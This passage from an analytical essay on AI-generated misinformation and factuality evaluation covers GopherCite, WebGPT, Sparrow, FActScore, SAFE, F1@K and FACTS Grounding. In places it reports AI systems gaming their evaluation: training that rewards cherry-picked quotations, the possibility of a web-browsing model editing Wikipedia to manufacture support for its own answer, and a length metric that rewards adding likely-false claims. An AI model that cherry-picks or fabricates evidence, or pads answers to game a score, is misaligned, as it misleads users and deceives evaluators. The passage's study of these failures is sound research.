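They mainly argue that demand, rather than supply, limits misinformation. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, vocal minority reads most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. These readers can already find all they want, and more text doesn't increase anyone's attention.

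Better quality would also change little, because most people would never see the improved fakes. AI may also help reliable journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that the gain in appeal for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times the gain for reliable news to outweigh that benefit. Suppose someone reads 980 reliable items and 20 misleading ones. If AI makes reliable items 1% more appealing, they read about 10 more of them. Misleading items would have to become 49% more appealing to add as many. But this comparison only counts items, and one false story about a vaccine may do more damage than ten sound reports on other subjects can offset.

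On personalisation, the 2023 paper argues that reaching people costs more than writing messages for them, and that targeted political messages have small effects. It also notes that language models at the time had no direct information about their users. Reach and lack of information are much weaker obstacles for an assistant that the user opens voluntarily and that remembers months of conversation.

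Gabriel and colleagues concede part of the sceptics' case. They call the prevalence of misinformation on social media "contentious", citing Altay among others, and accept that research had not settled whether or how it shapes political beliefs. They also report that recommendation algorithms influence what people see without measurably changing their political beliefs, and find little evidence that online political adverts sway votes. But in the same chapter they find "compelling evidence" that misinformation fuelled violence in India and Myanmar and contributed to preventable deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. When they discuss assistants, they do not use their concessions to estimate how large the four risks might be.

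The elections of 2024 were an early test. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes automated calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage as many as 20,000 New Hampshire voters from voting. But he also notes that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the UK, French or European elections. The security expert Bruce Schneier likewise says in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that he knows of no election anywhere that such fakes decided.

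Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. They argue that the predicted effects did not appear because mass persuasion is hard. Campaigns and their backers spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments had estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another large experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

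This is good evidence against the strongest predictions about fake videos and targeted propaganda, but weaker evidence about assistants. An influence shows up in an election result only if it is larger than the winner's margin, and adverts are one-way messages that most people ignore. By 2025, experiments were finding that conversations with language models could shift political opinions. Simon, Altay and Mercier also rely mostly on data from rich democracies with strong news media, and say that effects elsewhere could be larger.

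An incident from 2024 gives some support to the fear that people will stop believing true information. The Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, describes a viral post claiming that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and the reflection was missing because of the plane's angle. Researchers call the benefit that liars get from such doubts the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians dismissed real evidence as fake long before generative AI, and that partisanship and trust in the speaker determine whether the tactic works. We cannot tell from one incident whether AI has made it more effective.

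The sceptics' argument applies least to ordinary users of assistants. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside chatbots' unintended errors, although they expect these to mislead some people with little online experience. They also call the idea of AI systems forming relationships with people at scale in order to misinform them "entirely speculative". Their point about demand doesn't apply to these cases either. Unlike a reader of conspiracy websites looking for a certain kind of story, Ben wants the truth about his painkiller and would believe a false answer only because he trusts the assistant.

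## What did the first models that quoted their sources achieve?

Between December 2021 and September 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google described five language models that could look up text before answering. Four of them also showed where an answer came from. Sources help users check claims, and the researchers also wanted them to help the people whose ratings were used to train the models. Few raters can tell whether an unsourced answer about medieval tax law is true without a lot of research, but deciding whether a quotation supports a sentence is much easier.

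### RETRO and LaMDA

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind system with retrieval built into the model itself. RETRO cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database of nearly two trillion tokens and uses them to predict the next chunk. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with roughly a twenty-fifth of the parameters. On a set of factual questions, it was right 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a model of similar size that relied only on its training, but it gave its answers without references. Developers could also update RETRO by editing the database, which takes far less computation than retraining a model.

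Google's LaMDA drafted an answer and then checked it. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a chat about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft claimed that she had helped inspire the painter Joan Miró, but Miró had been active since 1918 and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA sent two queries to a search tool and found nothing to support the claim. It replaced the sentence with one about Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement and added a link.

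Of LaMDA's responses that contained claims about the world, raters could trace 73.2% to a known source. LaMDA gave a link in 65% of the responses that needed one. Thoppilan and colleagues call the second figure "citation accuracy", but they define it by whether a link is present, not whether the page supports the claim. They also warn that a response can be faithful to a known source and still be inaccurate.

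### How GopherCite worked

With only a link, the user still has to read the page and find the relevant passage. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, wanted the model to show the passage itself. Their system, GopherCite, which DeepMind announced in March 2022, was a further-trained version of Gopher. It worked in four steps:

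1. **Search.** Software sends the user's question, exactly as typed, to Google Search and fetches the top pages.
2. **Write.** The model generates many candidate answers (16 or 64 in the main tests). For each one it reads a long extract from one of the pages, then writes a short answer, the page's title and a quotation.
3. **Score.** A smaller model predicts how much people would like each candidate.
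4. **Answer or decline.** The system returns the candidate with the highest score, or "I don't know" if even that score is below a threshold.

GopherCite could not invent a quotation, because while it was quoting, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the page. It could still pick a passage that had little to do with the answer, which the scoring was meant to catch.

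Menick and colleagues collected about 33,000 comparisons to train the scoring model. In each one, a person chose between two candidate answers and also rated whether each was "plausible" and "supported". An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The raters marked this answer as supported because the quotation backed it up, but not as plausible because it didn't explain why.

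Each candidate has the answer first and the quotation second. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a candidate splits into two factors, where $c$ is the retrieved text:

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid \text{question}, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, \text{question}, c)$$

The first factor does not depend on the quotation, because the model writes the answer before the quotation. The passage may have influenced the answer, since the model had the page as input. But the model could also have answered from patterns in its training and then found a passage to match. If Ben had asked about ibuprofen and lisinopril, GopherCite might have answered "yes" because its training text often mentioned the interaction, and then quoted a leaflet that happened to agree. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their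 method does not ensure that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

Ben doesn't need to care about this, because a reliable leaflet is good evidence however the model came to quote it. It matters more to a developer trying to fix a wrong answer, because removing the quoted page from the search results may not help. The model could give the same answer and quote a different page.

### Results, and what it cost to decline

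Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported.

| | Factual questions (115) | Explanations (121) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with no selection | 50% | 46% |
| Highest-scoring of many answers | 80% | 67% |
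| The same, attempting only 70% of questions | Over 90% | Over 80% |

Much of GopherCite's success came from generating many answers and choosing well among them. On the factual questions, it came close to the 84% scored by answers and passages that people had picked from Wikipedia.

The tests were small, with margins of error of six or seven percentage points. The explanation questions were also easier than usual, because the researchers kept only those where the top Reddit answer included a link. When another DeepMind team later had people rate GopherCite on the same set of explanation questions, it scored 59% instead of 67%. That difference is within the margins of error, but it shows that the exact figures aren't very reliable.

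Declining to answer some questions improved the quality of the remaining answers but also removed some good ones. The next table shows this for 100 questions of each kind, calculated from the rounded percentages above.

| Per 100 questions | Factual: good | Factual: poor | Explanations: good | Explanations: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting all | 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 |
| Attempting 70 | 63 | 7 | 56 | 14 |
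| Lost by declining 30 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 19 |

On the factual questions, more than half of the answers that GopherCite withheld would have been good. Someone settling a pub argument would probably prefer to see all 100 answers, but for questions about medicines, losing 17 good answers to avoid 13 poor ones may well be worthwhile. A developer could adjust this balance by moving the threshold, and later work on abstention has looked for better signals of when a model is likely to be wrong. GopherCite scored answers by predicting whether raters would approve of them, so a false answer with a convincing quotation could score highly and pass.

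### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues found many such answers when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations and compared them with the test's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% truthful and 22.2% both truthful and informative. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore plausible and supported but untrue.

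When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were genuine and matched the answers, but the answers left out that one page described an advertisement and the other a work of fiction.

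A sentence can be supported by a document and still be false, either because the document is wrong or because the sentence changes the document's meaning. The Red Bull page was accurate, so a list of approved websites would not have prevented this error.

The instructions did cover such cases, since raters were supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The raters' comments suggest that many of them noticed the problem and accepted the answers anyway. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, which required a quotation for every answer. Hardly any web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there would have been nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. GopherCite did correctly answer a question about how much of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the myth that it is only 10%. Some other true statements don't fit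 into a quotation at all. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require going through every president's occupations.

### Why WebGPT did better on the same test

OpenAI's *WebGPT* came out three months before GopherCite. In it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a simple text-only web browser. To research a question, the model could issue up to 100 commands, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. It learned this from about 6,000 examples of people researching questions in the same browser. As with GopherCite, a second model then picked the best of up to 64 answers. People preferred the chosen answers to those written by the human researchers 56% of the time.

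WebGPT collected quotations first and then wrote its answer from them, whereas GopherCite wrote the answer before the quotation. WebGPT's order ties the answer more closely to the evidence, though its underlying model, GPT-3, could still add information from its training.

On TruthfulQA, WebGPT clearly improved on GPT-3, while GopherCite barely improved on Gopher. Lin and colleagues obtained the GPT-3 figures used here with instructions that encouraged truthful answers.

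| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT | 75% | 54% |
| Gopher | 31% | 21% |
| GopherCite | 22% | 22% |

GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher partly because it almost always gave a definite answer, and on this test a vague reply counts as truthful. WebGPT also nearly always tried to answer, so evasion does not explain its gain. (A trimming error left about 3% of the WebGPT models' answers empty, which counts as truthful, but this could not have raised the figures in the last column.)

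Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT did better because its training favoured reliable sources. Bing had already filtered the results, and the instructions asked for trustworthy references, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. Two other differences probably mattered too. WebGPT's raters accepted common knowledge as support, so it could have said that Red Bull doesn't give people wings without finding a page to quote. WebGPT could also reword its search when the first results were unhelpful, while GopherCite searched once, using the user's wording. Neither team tested these features separately, and the underlying models differed too, so the contribution of each is unknown.

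WebGPT still made bad mistakes. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It was right more often than GPT-3, but much less often than a person with internet access.

### Cherry-picked evidence

Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method rewards cherry-picking, a problem that DeepMind's 2024 report later raised in a footnote. Raters judged only whether the references supported the answer. They did no research themselves, because that would have been slow and subjective, so they could not notice evidence the model had left out. GopherCite's scoring model had the same limitation because it received only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the page.

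A simple calculation shows how weak a single quotation can be. Suppose a drug does nothing, but each trial of it has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. The probability that at least one of $n$ trials reports an effect is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This comes to 23% for five trials and 64% for twenty. So the more trials a model can search, the more likely it is to find one that supports the false claim, even though the trials together show more clearly that the drug does nothing.

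This is why OpenAI expected, in its summary of WebGPT, that citing sources would eventually "not be enough" to evaluate accuracy. In 2021, it thought it already saw signs of the problem.

WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. To test this, Nakano and colleagues took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Believing questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though they considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. The models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on that. OpenAI's summary states that the model "tends to reinforce the existing beliefs of users", which is more than this experiment can show.

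Both teams suggested debate as a remedy. One model would argue for a claim and another would look for quotations against it, so that a rater who read about one successful trial would also read about the nineteen that failed. Debate would address the problem of missing evidence, but it depends on people judging the exchange well, and the early results were mixed. In one study that DeepMind's researchers cited later in 2022, model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries. In another, showing people explanations did not make them more accurate.

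### Sparrow, and whether citations earn too much trust

WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the references. Nakano and colleagues worried that people might therefore rely on it too much, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question, where it could make more mistakes than a human would. They did not measure whether people did so.

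DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, extended GopherCite's approach to whole conversations (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Sparrow wrote eight replies, four using search results and four without, and returned the one that scored best on predicted human preference and on 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. This selection also determined whether to show evidence, since a question like "How are you?" doesn't need a source. It matched raters' judgements about when evidence was needed about 90% of the time. When Sparrow showed evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported in 78% of cases.

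An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, so some of the researchers also fact-checked what Sparrow said in 100 conversations. They judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true, but they knew which project they were assessing, and the people asking the questions had not been trying to get Sparrow to make errors. Glaese and colleagues remark that anyone who tries can easily find errors.

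After these conversations, participants called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy about 70% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that never searched. Sparrow was also more accurate, so the extra trust may have been deserved. To test the warning about authority, researchers would have to compare how often people believe the same wrong answer with and without a citation.

One of Sparrow's rules was not to give medical advice, but training did not make it any better at following this rule when people tried to get it to give such advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing web pages on medical topics. If so, search made Sparrow more willing to answer medical questions, even though its designers wanted it to hold back. Someone like Ben might then get a sourced answer about his tablets from a system that was supposed to send him to a doctor.

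### From prototypes to products

In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, lists the work that motivated the browser: WebGPT, GopherCite, LaMDA 2 and BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot that wrote its own search queries. Nicastro reported in *OpenAI Incorporates Web Search Into ChatGPT With Web Browser Plugin* that the browser used Bing and was at first open only to selected developers and paying subscribers.

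*New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023) reported that ChatGPT's browsing plugin could fetch information but not submit forms. WebGPT had a similar restriction. Nakano and colleagues explained that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and if raters then liked the answer, training would reinforce the behavior. They thought WebGPT was far too weak for this to be a serious danger, but argued that developers should have to provide stronger proof of safety as models improved.

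AI products that search the web and link to their sources spread quickly. Microsoft added a chatbot with footnoted links to Bing in February 2023. Google began showing AI-written summaries with links above its US search results in May 2024, OpenAI built search into ChatGPT that October, and Anthropic added web search with citations to its assistant Claude in March 2025.

These products usually put a link beside a sentence, as LaMDA did, instead of quoting an exact passage, as GopherCite did. Links suit answers that combine many pages, which GopherCite's single quotation could not support. But the reader has to open the page and look for a supporting passage, which may not be there. Later audits of commercial assistants therefore had to check each statement against the pages it cited.

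## How is the factual accuracy of long answers measured?

A person could judge one of GopherCite's short answers by reading a single quotation. A biography or a page of medical advice contains dozens of statements, some of which may be true and others false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted averages of 26 to 41 facts per biography for three AI products of the time. Wikipedia supported only some of the information in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

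Most researchers grade the individual claims in a long answer, because failing every answer that contains an error would treat one wrong date the same as an invented life story. It would also be harsher on longer answers. If each fact independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 35 facts is entirely correct only about half the time ($0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$).

### From an answer to a score

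The usual method has five steps, and in most versions language models do nearly all the work:

1. **Split.** Break the answer into short claims.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it means, so the grader puts in the title, *The Devil's Advocate*.
3. **Find evidence.** Look in Wikipedia or search the web.
4. **Label.** Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
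5. **Aggregate.** Turn the labels into a score.

The first step, splitting the answer into claims, can change the score a great deal. Suppose an answer states that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband in 1904, when the correct year is 1903. The sentence scores 0% if the grader checks it whole, but 67% if the grader checks the prize, the year and the husband separately, because only the year is wrong. *FActScore* uses small claims like these, which it calls atomic facts. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) instead checks factual elements within each sentence, partly because full splitting makes results unstable.

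### Checking biographies against Wikipedia

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers, so declining to answer does not lower the score. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

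They asked three products for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims, at about $4 per biography.

| | Searches the web | Declined to answer | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | 0.5% | 26 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | No | 14.2% | 35 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI | Yes | 9.3% | 41 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity AI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia article, but it made mistakes such as calling a baseball pitcher "of the Week" the pitcher "of the Year". Its citations did not indicate which sentences were accurate, since they appeared on 36% of supported sentences and 38% of unsupported ones.

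Models soon got much better at this task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, gave the same 183 names to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found support for about 94.5% of the claims in its 100-word biographies. They used a different automatic checker, which could also search Google, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Min and colleagues also built automatic versions of FActScore. For each of the three products, at least one version came within two percentage points of the human score. But the scores can be close even when many individual labels are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 claims are true, a grader that rejects 15 of the true ones and accepts 15 of the false ones still produces a score of 60%, with 30 labels wrong.

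When Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims with free use of the internet, FActScore's automatic labels matched the majority verdict only 70% of the time. Part of the disagreement arises because FActScore uses a single Wikipedia page as evidence. For instance, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore marked a true claim as unsupported. The method is therefore more useful for comparing models than for identifying which sentences to distrust.

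### LongFact and SAFE

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies. They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and built an automatic grader called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to DailyAI, SAFE ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops any that seem irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and repeats this up to five times before deciding whether the results support the claim.

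The researchers called SAFE's performance "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the raters.

If SAFE and the raters were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time ($0.72 + 0.76 \times 0.28$) and the raters at most 79%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. VentureBeat likewise argued that SAFE should have been compared with expert fact-checkers.

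The comparison was also uneven because SAFE and the human raters used different sources. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that the researchers tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The raters had checked those against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. A true claim missing from Wikipedia could therefore count as a human mistake and a success for SAFE, even if the rater had followed the instructions perfectly.

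Later tests of SAFE were less favourable. Its judgements matched those of Zhao and colleagues' raters, who could use the whole internet, 84% of the time. In a 2026 test on claims about research papers, it matched two postgraduates on 82% of judgements about content, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. SAFE is a useful and fairly accurate grader, but these results don't support calling it superhuman.

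SAFE is also slow. Without running steps in parallel, Zhao and colleagues needed 28 minutes and 49 cents to grade one answer with it. Their own method checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim Wikipedia doesn't support. Its ratings matched those of their raters 89% of the time, at about a seventh of the cost. They noticed that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and suspect that the extra text made its ratings less accurate.

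### Which statements count as claims?

SAFE is designed to check almost everything an answer contains. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "I am 1000% better" from one text and "3.2 is a number" from another. It also split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. An answer that gets the basic point right can therefore be credited for it several times.

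An alternative, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a specific event or state, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It reads neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements.

Even with better claims, the evidence often settles nothing. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results:

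| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported". In this sample, search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims. The others might have been false, true but hard to find evidence for, or too vague to check. A precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

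### How F1@K rewards length

A model could score 100% on FActScore by stating one safe fact and stopping. LongFact's researchers therefore combined precision with a measure of how much an answer contains. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $U$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+U} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

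The score is zero if no claim is supported. For an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims and $K = 64$, precision is $40/50 = 0.80$, recall is $40/64 = 0.625$, and $F_1@64$ is about 0.70.

The choice of $K$ can decide which answer wins. The table compares this answer with two invented ones.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
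| Medium | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Long | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With $K = 10$ the short answer ranks first, and with $K = 64$ the order reverses. The long answer then ranks first even though it has 36 unsupported claims, more than three times as many as the medium answer.

The formula also rewards guessing. While $S$ is below $K$, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+U+K}$$

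Adding one more claim increases the denominator by one, and also increases $S$ by one if the claim is supported. The expected score therefore rises whenever the new claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is 35% for the medium answer, and it can never exceed 50% because the score cannot exceed 1. So a model trained to maximise $F_1@64$ would gain from adding some claims that are probably wrong, until it reached 64 supported claims. Short-answer tests that penalise guessing are designed to create the opposite incentive.

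Nobody has a principled way to set $K$. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims per answer across all the models they test, so adding wordy models to the comparison can lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader, describes $K$ as the median number of *supported* claims, which is usually smaller and gives higher scores. Results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same $K$.

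Rewarding length matters because models tend to become less accurate as they write more. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography would contain nearly nine times as many errors. On a selection of LongFact topics, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

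One possible cause was that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as they were without the change (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). But precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They conclude that precision falls mostly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. A high $K$ would then encourage it to keep writing when its remaining material is least reliable.

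### FACTS Grounding

A hospital that asks an assistant to summarise a patient leaflet mainly needs to know whether the summary follows the leaflet. The FACTS Grounding benchmark, which Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, tests this. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works.

Each of its 1,719 tasks contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. In one, a user asks for the outcomes of a French study of pregnancies in women over 40. In others, users ask for summaries, rewrites or answers to specific questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The researchers kept 859 tasks private so that developers could not train their models on them.

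FACTS Grounding goes back to marking whole answers. A response counts as accurate only if the provided document supports every claim that needs support. A vague response could easily pass this test, so the graders also check whether each response addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", the response is fully grounded but counts as wrong.

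"Accurate" here means only that the document supports the response, which, as with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull, doesn't make it true.

### How often do the judges get it wrong?

Language models also judge the responses. Because models tend to favour their own output, Jacovi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared each model's verdicts with human ones on 402 responses. With the final instructions, GPT-4o wrongly passed 32% of the responses that humans had judged ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%.

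GPT-4o's judgments depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Across seven instruction templates, it passed between 18% and 98% of ungrounded responses. With the strictest template, it also rejected 39% of grounded responses.

In December 2025 DeepMind replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports each judge's precision and recall on 320 human-labeled responses, which is enough to calculate the number of mistakes.

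| Judge | Grounded responses rejected | Ungrounded responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 (17%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 (27%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |

A judge that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time on this set, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would never have caught a bad one. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to responses that should pass and those that should fail.

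If these error rates applied to every model on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, and one whose responses were never grounded would still score about 42%, provided the responses dealt with the request. The rates evidently vary, because OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, below that 42%, though some of its responses may have failed for evasiveness. So nobody can simply correct the scores for judge error, and small gaps between models deserve little weight.

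Changing the judges also means that old and new scores can't be compared. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an early leading score of 83.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the same tasks with the new judges, the highest score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't show a decline. No Anthropic model now serves as a judge, and the two models that do came second and third. Their high ranks might reflect favouritism, or DeepMind may simply have picked strong models as judges.

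### The wider FACTS suite

The December 2025 update made grounding one of four tests. The other three cover questions about images, short questions that a model must answer from memory, and questions that require a web search. The overall score is the average of the four.

| Model | Average | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
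| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same average score, but o3 was much better at answering from memory and much worse at keeping to a document, which is called grounding. For a hospital summarising leaflets, the grounding score is the relevant one, not the average. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than its predecessor on memory and search but slightly worse on grounding, so progress on one kind of factuality doesn't guarantee progress on another.

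The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that by March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.6% and on memory with 78.9%, while GPT-5.2 led on grounding. Developers have since released stronger models, so the leaders may well have changed.

### Harder tests in 2026

Long-form tests from 2023 and 2024 remain in use. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a June inventory of benchmark results, lists both FActScore and LongFact. But LongFact no longer separates the best models well. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that models in the GPT-5 family had reached a hallucination rate of about 1% on it, even without searching the web. LongFact's topics are mostly well documented, which makes them easy to write about and to check.

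HalluHard, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming. Many concern obscure material. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each answer, another model asks a follow-up question, for three rounds in total. Except in programming, the model under test has to cite a source for its claims, and the grader reads the source in full, including PDFs. SAFE, by contrast, uses only the short extracts that Google shows.

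A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one case, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited a real paper on the test, but the paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time.

The best model that Fan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of claims. Without search, the figure was about 60%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search.

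The contrast with LongFact's 1% shows how strongly the result depends on the questions. The 30% figure can't be read as the share of what assistants tell people that is false, because Fan and colleagues deliberately picked difficult subjects and a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source. But a lawyer or a doctor may well ask about obscure material, and for them LongFact's 1% would be badly misleading.

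Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations increased in later rounds, which they attribute to earlier errors. Zhao and colleagues found almost no such effect within a single biography. Both results can be right because a follow-up question may ask about the thing the model got wrong, while a biography can move on to another part of the person's life.

The grader matched human judgements about content 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE. This result is encouraging, but the check covered only ten answers, with about 120 claims. The two postgraduates needed around ten hours for it because they had to understand the papers first. As tests get harder and their subjects more specialised, fewer people can tell whether the automatic grader is right.

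### What a high score can hide

An answer can get full marks for precision and still mislead. Suppose Ben asks about his painkiller again, and the assistant replies:

> Ibuprofen relieves pain and reduces fever. Pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure. Many people with high blood pressure take painkillers from time to time.

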